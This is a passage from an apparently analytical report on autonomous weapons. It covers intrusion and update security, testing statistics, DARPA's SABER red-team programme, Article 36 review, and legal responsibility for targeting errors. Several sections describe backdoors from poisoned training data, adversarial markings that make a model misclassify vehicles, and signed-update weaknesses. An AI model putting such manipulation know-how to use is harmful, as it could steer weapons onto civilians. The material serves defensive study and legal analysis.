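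Operators can miss even obvious signs. Another team rebooted a weapon system in the middle of a test, and the operators did not suspect an intrusion because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so people ignored it. These cases support Vignard's argument about surprising behaviour, because the operators had already learned from ordinary faults to ignore a warning sign.

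### Long missions and shared flaws

Vignard warns that a weapon on a long mission without communications gives an adversary more time to find and exploit a flaw. The weapon's operators may be unable to repair it, recall it or even tell whether someone has compromised it. She cites an estimate that software flaws go unrepaired for ten months on average. She also cites Heartbleed, a flaw that existed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. A weapon that leaves for several months will therefore probably carry some flaws unknown to its own side at launch.

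A longer mission raises the risk of intrusion only if the adversary has a way in. If an adversary has a 1 percent chance each day of getting into a weapon it can reach by radio, its chance is about 45 percent over a 60-day mission and about 0.04 percent over a one-hour flight. A weapon with no receiver can't be broken into remotely, however long the mission lasts. The Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antennas for a control link, so nobody could have taken them over by radio in flight.

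Isolating a weapon moves the risk of intrusion to the period before launch. One weapon system in the 2018 audit kept out remote users but not insiders or people with physical access. A supplier, a maintenance worker or a compromised planning computer could introduce a change that takes effect weeks later, when nobody can correct it. Weapons that connect only occasionally during a mission may combine the weaknesses of isolated and connected weapons, since a brief contact could let an intruder in but be too short for a full repair.

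A programmed time limit helps because it works without a communications link. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires such weapons to complete engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, or to stop or ask an operator if they cannot. A reliable clock can enforce the time limit, but the area limit depends on position data that an adversary may have falsified.

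Shared software makes any flaw more valuable to an adversary. The adversary can capture one drone, study it for months and use what it learns against every drone with the same software. A compromised update server is worse, because the deployer's own system then delivers the adversary's change to the whole fleet. A Rowhammer backdoor made for one memory chip may fail on another, because different chips flip different bits, even when they come from the same manufacturer.

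Vignard points out that after one subverted weapon struck the wrong target, a military might also ground the whole class while it investigated whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an adversary. An adversary facing thousands of drones could gain more from the grounding than from the strike itself.

### Signed updates and secure boot

Repairing a fleet requires an update channel, which is itself a way in. The DoD directive creates this tension by requiring tests to confirm that weapons with AI can be reprogrammed quickly, as well as protection against tampering. **Signed updates** reduce the risk. The maker computes a hash of the file, like the image hashes described earlier, and uses a secret key to produce a signature:

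signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the update)

The weapon installs the update only if

Verify(public key, hash of the received update, signature) = valid

The weapon needs only the public key to check an update's signature. That key can't be used to create signatures, so an adversary who captures the weapon still can't sign a false update. A deployer would also want to encrypt the model to hide it from someone who captures the weapon.

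**Secure boot** applies the same check every time the weapon starts. Permanent code in the processor checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on until the targeting software loads. If a check fails, the weapon does not start. The checks should cover the weights, target list and maps as well as the programs, because an intruder could redirect the weapon by altering this data and leaving the programs unchanged.

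A valid signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data will pass the signature check if the maker signs it, and so will anything signed with a stolen key. An adversary might also reinstall an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the weapon blocks earlier versions.

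Secure boot also does not detect changes to memory after the weapon has started. Software could hash the weights again during the mission, which would reveal changes to them unless the intruder had also altered the checking program. A small model with five million 16-bit weights takes up 10 megabytes, which even a small computer can hash in well under a second.

### AI that finds software flaws

Programs have searched for flaws in other programs for years. Vignard describes a 2016 DARPA competition in which programs had to find and repair flaws within seconds rather than the usual months. The team behind the winning program, Mayhem, later received a Pentagon contract to look for flaws in military software.

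The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Signed updates also depend on cryptography, but the companies named no algorithms, so the statement is not evidence that any weapon is affected.

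Better tools help both intruders and defenders, and who gains more depends largely on how quickly the deployer fixes the flaws it finds. Suppose a weapon has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, and an adversary has the same chance of finding each remaining flaw, independently of the others. The first row below matches the programme in the 2018 audit that had fixed only one of 20 flaws. The chances of finding a flaw are invented.

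| Flaws left unrepaired | Chance of a way in if the adversary finds 5% of flaws | Chance of a way in if AI raises this to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 62% | 99% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |

A deployer that repairs 18 of the flaws is safer against an adversary with better tools than a deployer that repairs only one is against an adversary with the old tools. But a deployer that uses AI only to find more flaws, without repairing them, gains nothing.

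Repairs can be slow even when the maker knows about a problem. The *GPUThor* team told NVIDIA about its findings on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the findings private for almost four months, until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The notice would not itself fix the problem. Weaknesses in memory chips are harder to fix than those in software because the deployer may have to replace the hardware.

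AI probably favours the defender while a weapon is still being designed, because the defender has the source code and can search it for flaws before an adversary has a copy. Once the weapon is in service, AI probably favours the intruder until repairs become much faster. This judgement rests on the record of slow repairs rather than on published trials of AI against weapons. Makers of cheap drones can put corrected software into the next batch, so they could adapt faster than makers of aircraft that stay in service for decades. They would still have to invest in security, and the unencrypted computer in the Molniya suggests that its makers gave security a low priority.

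## Testing, legal review and tracing a failure

A deployer can repair only the flaws it knows about, and it finds most of them by testing. Lawyers also need the error rates from tests to review a new weapon, and investigators use test results as a baseline when a weapon hits the wrong target.

### What clean trials prove

Suppose a weapon fails on a share *p* of its missions, and each mission is independent of the others. Then

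chance of *n* trials without a failure = (1 − *p*)^*n*

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A deployer that sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Claiming a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if there is a single failure. For very small tests, the exact formula gives somewhat lower limits than 3/*n*.

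| Trials, all without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Here, 95 percent confidence means that a weapon with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. Some bad weapons will still pass if enough of them are tested. If ten developers each submit a weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 missions, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one completes 3,000 trials without a failure.

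Ukraine has recommended drones for purchase on far less evidence. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a trial in which drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

A drone that hits its target half the time would pass this test half the time. The test may be a sensible way to find useful weapons quickly in a war, when a miss wastes only a cheap drone. But three attempts provide almost no evidence about rare errors, and the published scenario mentions no civilian vehicles that a drone could have struck by mistake.

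The limit also depends on what counts as a trial. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames, or 100 seconds of video at 30 frames a second, are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If each trial is a single object, a drone with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 that passes over 1,000 harmless objects per mission will wrongly identify about one of them as a target each time.

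### Conditions outside the test

The 3/*n* limit holds only if the trials resemble a random sample of real missions. Suppose a weapon never fails in clear weather but fails on 20 percent of missions in fog, and a quarter of its missions are in fog. After 3,000 trials in clear weather without a failure, its deployer would claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent, but the true rate would be 5 percent.

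Testers can run separate trials for each set of conditions, but the number of trials grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, three altitudes and three kinds of terrain make 36 combinations, which would take 108,000 clean trials at 3,000 each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the common shortcut of splitting one dataset at random into training and test data, which leaves unfamiliar conditions out of the test.

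### An adversary who chooses the conditions

Random trials estimate an average, whereas an adversary looks for the worst case:

average failure rate = sum over situations of (how often the situation occurs × chance of failure in it)

worst-case failure rate = highest chance of failure in any situation the adversary can create

Suppose a certain marking always makes a model classify a truck as a tank, and one scene in a million contains that marking by chance. A test with 3,000 random scenes has a 0.3 percent chance of including the marking. An adversary who knows about it can paint it on every truck in a convoy and raise the rate of this failure from an average of one in a million to a worst case of 100 percent.

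*White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, argues that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present. This is slightly too strong, because ordinary tests can catch crude poisoning. They can't catch a backdoor whose trigger the testers never try.

Testers can instead play the adversary, but then the result depends on how good they are at it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examined SABRE, a defence for image classifiers that a leading security conference had accepted. SABRE's developers reported that manipulation succeeded only 11 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent against the best earlier defence. Their test code contained a bug, and correcting one line raised the success rate to 100 percent. The developers had also not tested any manipulation designed specifically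 to defeat SABRE, which a real adversary would try.

### Evidence from other sources

**Simulation** makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but the 3/*n* limit then applies to the simulated weapon in the simulated world. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. Software can search for scenarios in which the weapon fails, and engineers can then check the worst ones in flight. A search that finds no failures does not support a 3/*n* claim, because its scenarios are not a random sample. *White paper* rates the search tools at 5 to 6 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness and lists jamming, false signals and sensor denial as next steps.

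Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. Their methods could show that a classifier relies on the ground around a vehicle, so testers would know to try new terrain. These methods do not produce a failure rate, and their explanations can mislead, as in the earlier example where software pointed to the sky to explain why an image was classified as a truck.

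Monitoring during use can provide test data from real missions, as long as someone records each strike and identifies what was hit. This evidence arrives after the harm, and it shows mistaken strikes better than missed targets, because a wrongly struck car leaves a wreck while a tank that the weapon flew past usually leaves no trace in the data.

Data-origin records list where each training image came from, who labelled it and which models were trained on it. They cannot prove that an image is harmless, and are mainly useful when a deployer discovers that a supplier was compromised and needs to identify every weapon containing a model trained on that supplier's images.

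A **red team** is a group authorised to act as the adversary and manipulate a system to find its weaknesses. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that traditional cyber red teams typically lack expertise in machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of a state's intelligence service. It recommends government-led exercises that combine the two, but says it is unclear how a red team could test for poisoned pretraining data.

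### DARPA's SABER programme

The largest public effort to build such a team for weapons is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which is unrelated to the SABRE defence. DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have mostly tested manipulations in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, so the security risks of military AI in operation "remain largely unknown". Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective contractors that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. He manages the programme, so he had reason to stress the gap. Three months earlier, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) had set out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, but such tests still need a team able to carry them out.

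SABER's red team combines physical objects, adversarial inputs, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model, even though an adversary could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the radio links. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about each system, to show how much an adversary's knowledge matters.

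The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months trying to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then nine months trying to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, scored by

red-team effectiveness = 1 ÷ (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under manipulation divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the manipulation on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. With equal weights and values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 2. If the red team then halves *P* to 0.3, the score rises by 25 percent to 2.5, which exceeds the programme's target of a 20 percent gain by the third experiment. But cutting *T* from 0.5 to 0.2 instead would raise the score by the same amount without further damaging the system.

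The score therefore measures how quickly the red team improves, not how often a weapon would strike the wrong object. Reduced speed and failed missions are also poor measures of that error, since a mission counts as failed whether an adversary steers the drone onto a civilian car or the drone crashes in a field. A questioner in DARPA's FAQ assumed the ground vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA off-road driving programme. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that in October 2026 RACER vehicles found targets by themselves in an exercise, with a person approving each simulated shot. Manipulating that search would be a more relevant test than slowing the vehicles down.

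DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. If the schedule runs from those dates, the drone exercise will begin in the spring or summer of 2027. Part of the programme is classified, so the most useful findings may never become public.

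### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of AP I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not joined, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. The article does not require a state to publish a review or show it to anyone else.

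*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that an AI system for target recognition functions as a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre. On this view, states' duty of legal review extends beyond munitions to decision-support software that recognises targets.

A legal reviewer assessing a learned component needs to know at least which classes it can output, which of those classes the weapon may strike, and where and when commanders intend to use the weapon. The reviewer also needs to know how often the component errs in those conditions, how many trials each error rate is based on, where the training data and any base model came from, and who can change the weights. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewer must judge whether commanders can direct the weapon at military objectives reliably enough in the intended conditions.

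A review that covers only the target recognition model can miss the cause of harm. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that movement or navigation software can determine how well targeting works, so reviewers must examine the parts together. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently failed to clear a building, and a review of its ability to recognise propane tanks would not have predicted that.

Congress recently added provisions on legal review to its rules on reporting waivers for autonomous weapons, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Pentagon policy separately requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports.

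### When an update should reopen the review

Once engineers retrain a model, the earlier trials no longer support an upper limit on its failure rate, because those trials tested different weights. Repeating the trials after every retraining may be impossible. At 50 flights a day, 3,000 trials take 60 days, and a company that retrains every week would release eight more versions in that time.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US policy requires a system to be tested again after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning, to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. Lundgren and Wood conclude that weapons that learn in real time almost certainly cannot pass the required tests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties each approval to one identified state of the system and records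 whether its model is fixed, versioned or attested. An unauthorised learning update would be grounds for revoking the approval.

Article 36 does not specify how large a change must be to require a new review. A workable rule would be to reopen the legal review whenever an update changes a fact that the reviewer relied on. New target classes, a different sensor, a new kind of terrain or a lower threshold would all qualify, as would an error rate outside the limits in the original approval. Smaller updates would need only a technical retest against those limits. Engineers could run the old and new models on 10,000 recorded scenes, and if their outputs differed on 40, people would need to inspect only those 40. This would catch many accidental changes with little work, but it would probably miss a new backdoor.

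### Whether opaque models defeat the review

Lawyers disagree about whether a reviewer can assess the legality of a model that nobody can interpret. *The LLM Mirage* argues that existing law is adequate because a review concerns a weapon's effects. It calls such reviews "both required and practically implementable", even for systems without a physical form. *Algorithmic fog of war* concludes that fully opaque AI is inconsistent with states' obligations, because states cannot meet key requirements if they cannot foresee or explain its behaviour. It adds that designers may deliberately make a weapon's behaviour partly random so that opponents cannot learn to exploit it, which makes the weapon even harder to predict.

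Opacity makes it harder to know how often a weapon will strike the wrong object. Engineers can fire an artillery shell at a few ranges and temperatures and use physics to predict where it will land at the ones in between. They have no comparable theory for a neural network, so good results in light snow and heavy rain do not guarantee a good result in sleet. If a reviewer did know the error rate exactly, they would not also need to know why the errors occurred, so opacity alone seems a weak reason to reject a weapon.

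Existing legal review is probably adequate for a machine-learning weapon with a narrow use, such as a missile that recognises warships in a closed area of sea, because testers can cover most of the conditions it will meet. It is much less convincing for a drone that may search any town in any season. The reviewer could approve such a drone only for the places and conditions in which it has been tested, and commanders would be responsible for staying within those limits.

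### Telling malfunction, human error and subversion apart

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber operations among the causes of unintended engagements, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If a drone hits a bus, an outside observer may not be able to tell which of these was the cause. An investigator who has the weapon's records can distinguish many of them, mainly by replaying the sensor data through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the results, as described earlier.

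| Possible cause | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model error | The trusted copy makes the same mistake, and also errs on similar scenes with no unusual object in them |
| Human error | The model and software match the approved versions, but someone entered the wrong area or target list, or approved a doubtful target |
| Adversarial input | The trusted copy makes the same mistake until investigators mask one object or pattern in the recording |
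| Backdoor | One object causes the mistake in many scenes, but has no such effect on a model retrained from trusted data |
| Intrusion into the weapon | The weights or settings differ from the approved version, or the trusted copy gives a different answer |
| False sensor or position data | The recording conflicts with another instrument or with the place where the wreckage lies |

These signs can suggest a cause but don't prove it. An adversarial pattern designed for one model may also fail against a retrained one, and so be mistaken for a backdoor. The effect of a shortcut that a model learned by accident can disappear when investigators mask part of the image, and so be mistaken for deliberate deception. Training records help in both cases because they can show whether anyone put the suspicious object into the training images. Causes can also combine, as when an intruder changes a target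 list and a careless operator approves the result.

The weapon therefore needs to record its raw sensor data, its position, the time, every human command, the model's outputs and confidence scores, and the hashes of the model's weights and settings. Decision-support software needs to record the prompt, the documents it retrieved, its answer and the name of the person who approved the target. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording a named officer for each verdict, escalation and approval.

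A log is of little use if an intruder or an embarrassed deployer can rewrite it. One protection is to link the entries:

hash of entry *i* = Hash(contents of entry *i*, hash of entry *i* − 1)

Changing one old entry changes every hash after it. If the deployer gives the latest hash to an outside body soon after each mission, that body learns nothing about the contents but can later check whether anyone has altered the log. An intruder who already controls the computer could still write false entries from the start, so a separate recorder connected directly to the sensors would be safer.

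Ten minutes of video at 4 megabits a second takes up only 300 megabytes, so storing a record is easy, but recovering it from a drone that explodes on its target is hard. A radio burst before impact can reveal the drone's position and may not get through jamming, and a hardened memory chip may end up with the enemy. A second drone that films the strike from a distance avoids both problems if it can store its video and fly home.

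Without logs, investigators have only wreckage to examine, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. They can learn from it what the weapon was able to do, but not what output its model produced in the last seconds of flight.

### The ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Even the side that launches an autonomous weapon may know very little about its own strike. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him saying "everything it sees will be killed". The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that piloted drones searched the area afterwards and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed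 truck.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test (Small Wars Journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026), and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in autonomous drones. Even if his account is accurate, it does not establish what most of the ten drones did. Some may have missed, crashed or hit something that the search did not find. The area was heavily contested, so other weapons could have killed the soldiers or destroyed the truck. The soldiers would have been unlawful targets if they were wounded or trying to surrender when the drones reached them, but nobody could tell that from the remains.

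One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily. The published facts support neither that conclusion nor its opposite, because they include no hit rate and no comparison with piloted drones. Ten recorded flights would have provided a hit rate, but even if none had hit a wrong target, the true rate of wrong strikes could still have been as high as one mission in four.

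## When an unexpected error makes an attack unlawful

A civilian death caused by a machine's error, such as a drone mistaking a bus for a tank, is not in itself a violation of IHL. Legality depends on what the commander knew, should have known, and could feasibly have done. The cases below involve no adversary; the next section covers errors that do.

Using AI does not make an attack unlawful either. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in targeting.

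### What a commander has to find out

Article 57 of AP I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. Quéguiner explains that this duty extends only to what is feasible, which States generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

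These rules concern expectations rather than results. *Algorithmic fog of war* concludes that IHL does not penalise people who acted reasonably and in good faith but fell short through accident, bad luck or a reasonable mistake. But they must consider all the available information, including how the surroundings affect the weapon. Wind, visibility and distance matter for a shell, while the season, the type of road and the number of civilians nearby could matter for a model. Commanders need a reasonable idea of how the model will behave in that place, but they do not need to understand its internal workings.

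Someone has to tell commanders and operators about a system's weaknesses. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft. *Algorithmic fog of war* attributes this partly to poor efforts to find the system's weaknesses during design, which left its operators unaware of them. A commander who never asks for the test results is in a much worse legal position than one who asks and is given false results.

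### A summer-tested system on a snowy road

Suppose a commander wants to use drones to stop supply trucks on a road that civilians also use. The drones find and strike military trucks without further approval. In summer tests, the drones' targeting model found 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of civilian vehicles. The road carries 20 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles a day. In January, when snow covers the road, the model finds only 60 percent of the trucks and wrongly flags 10 percent of the civilian vehicles. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that every flagged vehicle is struck.

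| | Summer | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks struck per day | 18 | 12 |
| Civilian vehicles struck per day | 2 | 20 |
| Share of strikes that hit a military truck | 90% | 38% |

**The error rate is known from tests.** In summer, the commander can expect the drones to hit two civilian vehicles a day, and the chance of hitting at least one is 87 percent. The commander can foresee such strikes, even though each may be a mistake by the model. If an operator could feasibly check the video before each strike, omitting that check would violate Article 57 even at a 1 percent error rate. If no further precaution is feasible, the commander must still weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

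That weighing is awkward because the proportionality rule was written mainly for bystanders near a military target, but here the drone aims at the civilian vehicle itself. If the whole day's mission is one attack on a supply line, the harm to the two vehicles looks incidental. If each strike is a separate attack, two of the 20 are attacks on civilians, and the commander has to argue that each was a lawful mistake. AP I does not clearly settle which reading is right.

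**The commander knows that conditions differ from the tests.** In January the commander knows that the road is snowy and that the tests took place in summer, but does not know the new error rates. One feasible precaution is to fly the drones for a day with their weapons locked and compare what they flag with what people see in the video. Launching without this check, or an equally good one, would violate Article 57 even if the drones happened to hit only trucks.

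Even if the model wrongly flagged none of 200 civilian vehicles in a trial, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or three vehicles a day. If there is no time for a trial, the commander can require operator approval for each strike, limit the drones to a stretch of road without civilians, use another weapon or call off the attack.

**Nobody could foresee the failure.** Suppose instead that engineers had trained and tested the model on snowy roads and the commander had taken every feasible precaution, but the drones still struck a van because of a combination of load, ice and light that had never come up. The commander would probably have broken no rule.

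Fewer failures are unforeseeable than it may appear. A commander can often foresee the kind of failure without foreseeing the exact case, as with the hot radiators in the earlier example. A failure also stops being unforeseeable once it has happened. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that the deployer must then find and correct the cause or withdraw the weapon, and that the remedy should cover every system with the same algorithm. If thousands of drones share the same weights, one mistaken strike puts the deployer on notice about all of them.

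### When an unreliable weapon becomes indiscriminate

IHL sets no maximum error rate. No weapon is perfectly accurate, and *Algorithmic fog of war* notes that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. It urges states to consider what numerical standard they would accept for opaque AI. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against treating the required certainty as a single threshold, partly because targeting does not work that way in practice.

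The closest precedent concerns the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket that Croatian Serb forces fired at Zagreb in 1995. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered it indiscriminate because it was too inaccurate to aim at specific targets in the city. The same rocket might have been lawful against a large base in open country.

The model in the snow can still distinguish military vehicles to some extent. Only 9 percent of the vehicles on the road are military, compared with 38 percent of those it flags, so a lawyer could argue that the system still targets military objectives, though inaccurately. But under AP I, anyone in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are, and a similar rule covers objects normally used for civilian purposes. A soldier who thought a vehicle was more likely to be civilian than military could not lawfully fire at it, and it would be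 strange if a commander could avoid that rule by sending a drone. Knowingly using the system on that road without human checks therefore seems indiscriminate. Even at a far lower error rate, a commander can breach the duty to take precautions by skipping a feasible check that would have prevented some of the errors.

Some lawyers would apply a stricter test. *Algorithmic fog of war* cites the view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. Taken literally, that would rule out most machine-learning weapons. Hughes, a legal scholar, comes close to this position. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons could lawfully use deep learning to recognise targets only in very narrow circumstances, and that they should not use it at all unless it can understand context and explain itself.

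### Honest and reasonable mistakes

A commander's strongest defence is a mistake that was both honest and reasonable. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, discuss two examples that the lawyer Marko Milanovic took from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. In one, an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew's map was out of date. Milanovic considers that mistake honest but probably not reasonable, because planners could have taken many feasible precautions.

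In the other case, a pilot bombed a railway bridge just as a train came onto it, then fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. The lawyers who reviewed the case for the tribunal's prosecutor disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless. The same question would arise if a commander relaunched a drone after its first mistaken strike without finding out what had happened.

*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) applies the idea to AI, using the example of an automatic gun that guards a base. After dark, villagers fleeing an armed group approach with machetes for protection. They ignore the warnings, and the gun identifies them as a threat. The paper concludes that firing without confirmation violates IHL, but that firing does not violate it if the commander asks human sentries to check, they also see a threat, and no other precaution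 is feasible. Legality depends on whether the commander did enough to verify the target, regardless of whether the false information came from a machine or a sentry.

The Minab school strike is harder to excuse as a reasonable mistake if the preliminary finding about an outdated database is right. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented it. Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the last day or two, but they had little reason to doubt the list without older images to compare. The individual reviewers may therefore have made reasonable mistakes, even though the organisation acted unreasonably.

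### Responsibility of the state

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations. Acts of its armed forces always count as its own, even when a commander exceeds orders. In *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity*, Arai-Takahashi describes state responsibility as an objective regime that does not depend on fault, so nobody has to prove intent. In *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, Yang (2025) adds that a state can be responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon without adequate testing or legal review.

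If the commander skips the feasible check on the snowy road, the state is responsible whether or not anyone can prove what the commander was thinking. Responsibility for an unforeseeable failure is harder to determine, because lawyers disagree about whether the rule of distinction itself contains a mental element. Pacholska finds modest support for the view that it does, including a 2005 decision on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. On that view, an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule. Others read the rule as objective, so that striking civilians breaches it whatever the commander believed. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* notes that few lawyers treat mistake as a separate excuse for a state that has breached an obligation.

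A state might instead plead that its weapon malfunctioned. According to Pacholska, a simple mechanical malfunction usually excuses a state, while an overlooked design flaw may not. A misclassification seems closer to a design flaw, because nothing has broken and the software has calculated the output that its weights produce. A state also cannot use this excuse if it accepted the risk, as it arguably does when it fields a model it knows will sometimes fail in ways nobody has identified.

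### Criminal responsibility of the commander

A court needs much more to convict a person. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, is not enough. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates the required mental state, so an honest belief that a bus was a tank can be a defence even if it was unreasonable.

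Article 85 of AP I, which lists grave breaches that states must prosecute, sets a lower threshold. It covers "wilfully" attacking civilians, and the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies that word to anyone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". The Yugoslav tribunal adopted this reading in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal excluded **negligence**, where a person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed.

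| | Violation of IHL | Crime under the Rome Statute | Grave breach under Article 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate known from tests | If the commander skips a feasible precaution or expects excessive harm | Possible if the commander knows the harm will be clearly excessive | Possible if the commander does not care whether targets are military |
| Conditions known to differ from the tests | If the commander skips a feasible check | Unlikely, because suspecting a risk is not knowledge | Possible if the commander sees the risk and accepts it, but not for carelessness |
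| Failure nobody could foresee | Probably not, but disputed | No | No |

The Rome Statute gives commanders a perverse incentive to skip testing. A commander who ran the trial on the snowy road would know about the 10 percent error rate. At that rate, the chance that the drones would hit no civilian vehicle in a day is less than one in a billion. The commander would therefore know that the attack would harm civilians, and could face prosecution if that harm was clearly excessive. A commander who skipped the trial would only suspect a problem and would probably be safe from prosecution at the ICC. *Algorithmic fog of war* similarly warns that opacity could shield users by keeping them ignorant.

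Hathaway and Khan argue that national courts can still punish recklessness, because the Rome Statute's high bar suits a court of last resort and does not limit other law. They cite the former prosecutor Alex Whiting, who describes the typical reckless commander as someone who has time to reflect but is indifferent to whether targets are military or civilian. That could describe a commander who sends drones trained in summer conditions over a snowy road without asking questions. The law professor Jens Ohlin objects that if intent included recklessness, commanders who knowingly caused lawful incidental harm would also be guilty of attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan treat incidental harm as a separate issue, but known error rates make the two harder to separate, because the drone strikes civilian vehicles directly and the commander expects it to.

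Prosecutions are rare in any case. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the strike was unintentional.

Commanders can also be liable at the ICC for crimes by their forces that they "should have known" about, a standard close to negligence. But this liability requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. Hughes cites a proposal to compare a commander who cannot control an autonomous weapon with one who lets drunk or unstable soldiers operate. The comparison is sensible, but a court would have to extend the law to adopt it.

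### Developers and reviewers

An engineer who trains a model on summer images does not normally "plan or decide upon" any particular attack, so Article 57 does not apply to them directly. They could be an accomplice, but usually only if someone else commits a crime. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable in this way under the Rome Statute. The Statute's main provision on assistance covers people who act "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, which rarely describes a company selling software for profit. The Special Court for Sierra Leone convicted the former Liberian president Charles Taylor under a lower standard, by which it was enough to be aware of a substantial likelihood that one's help would contribute to crimes.

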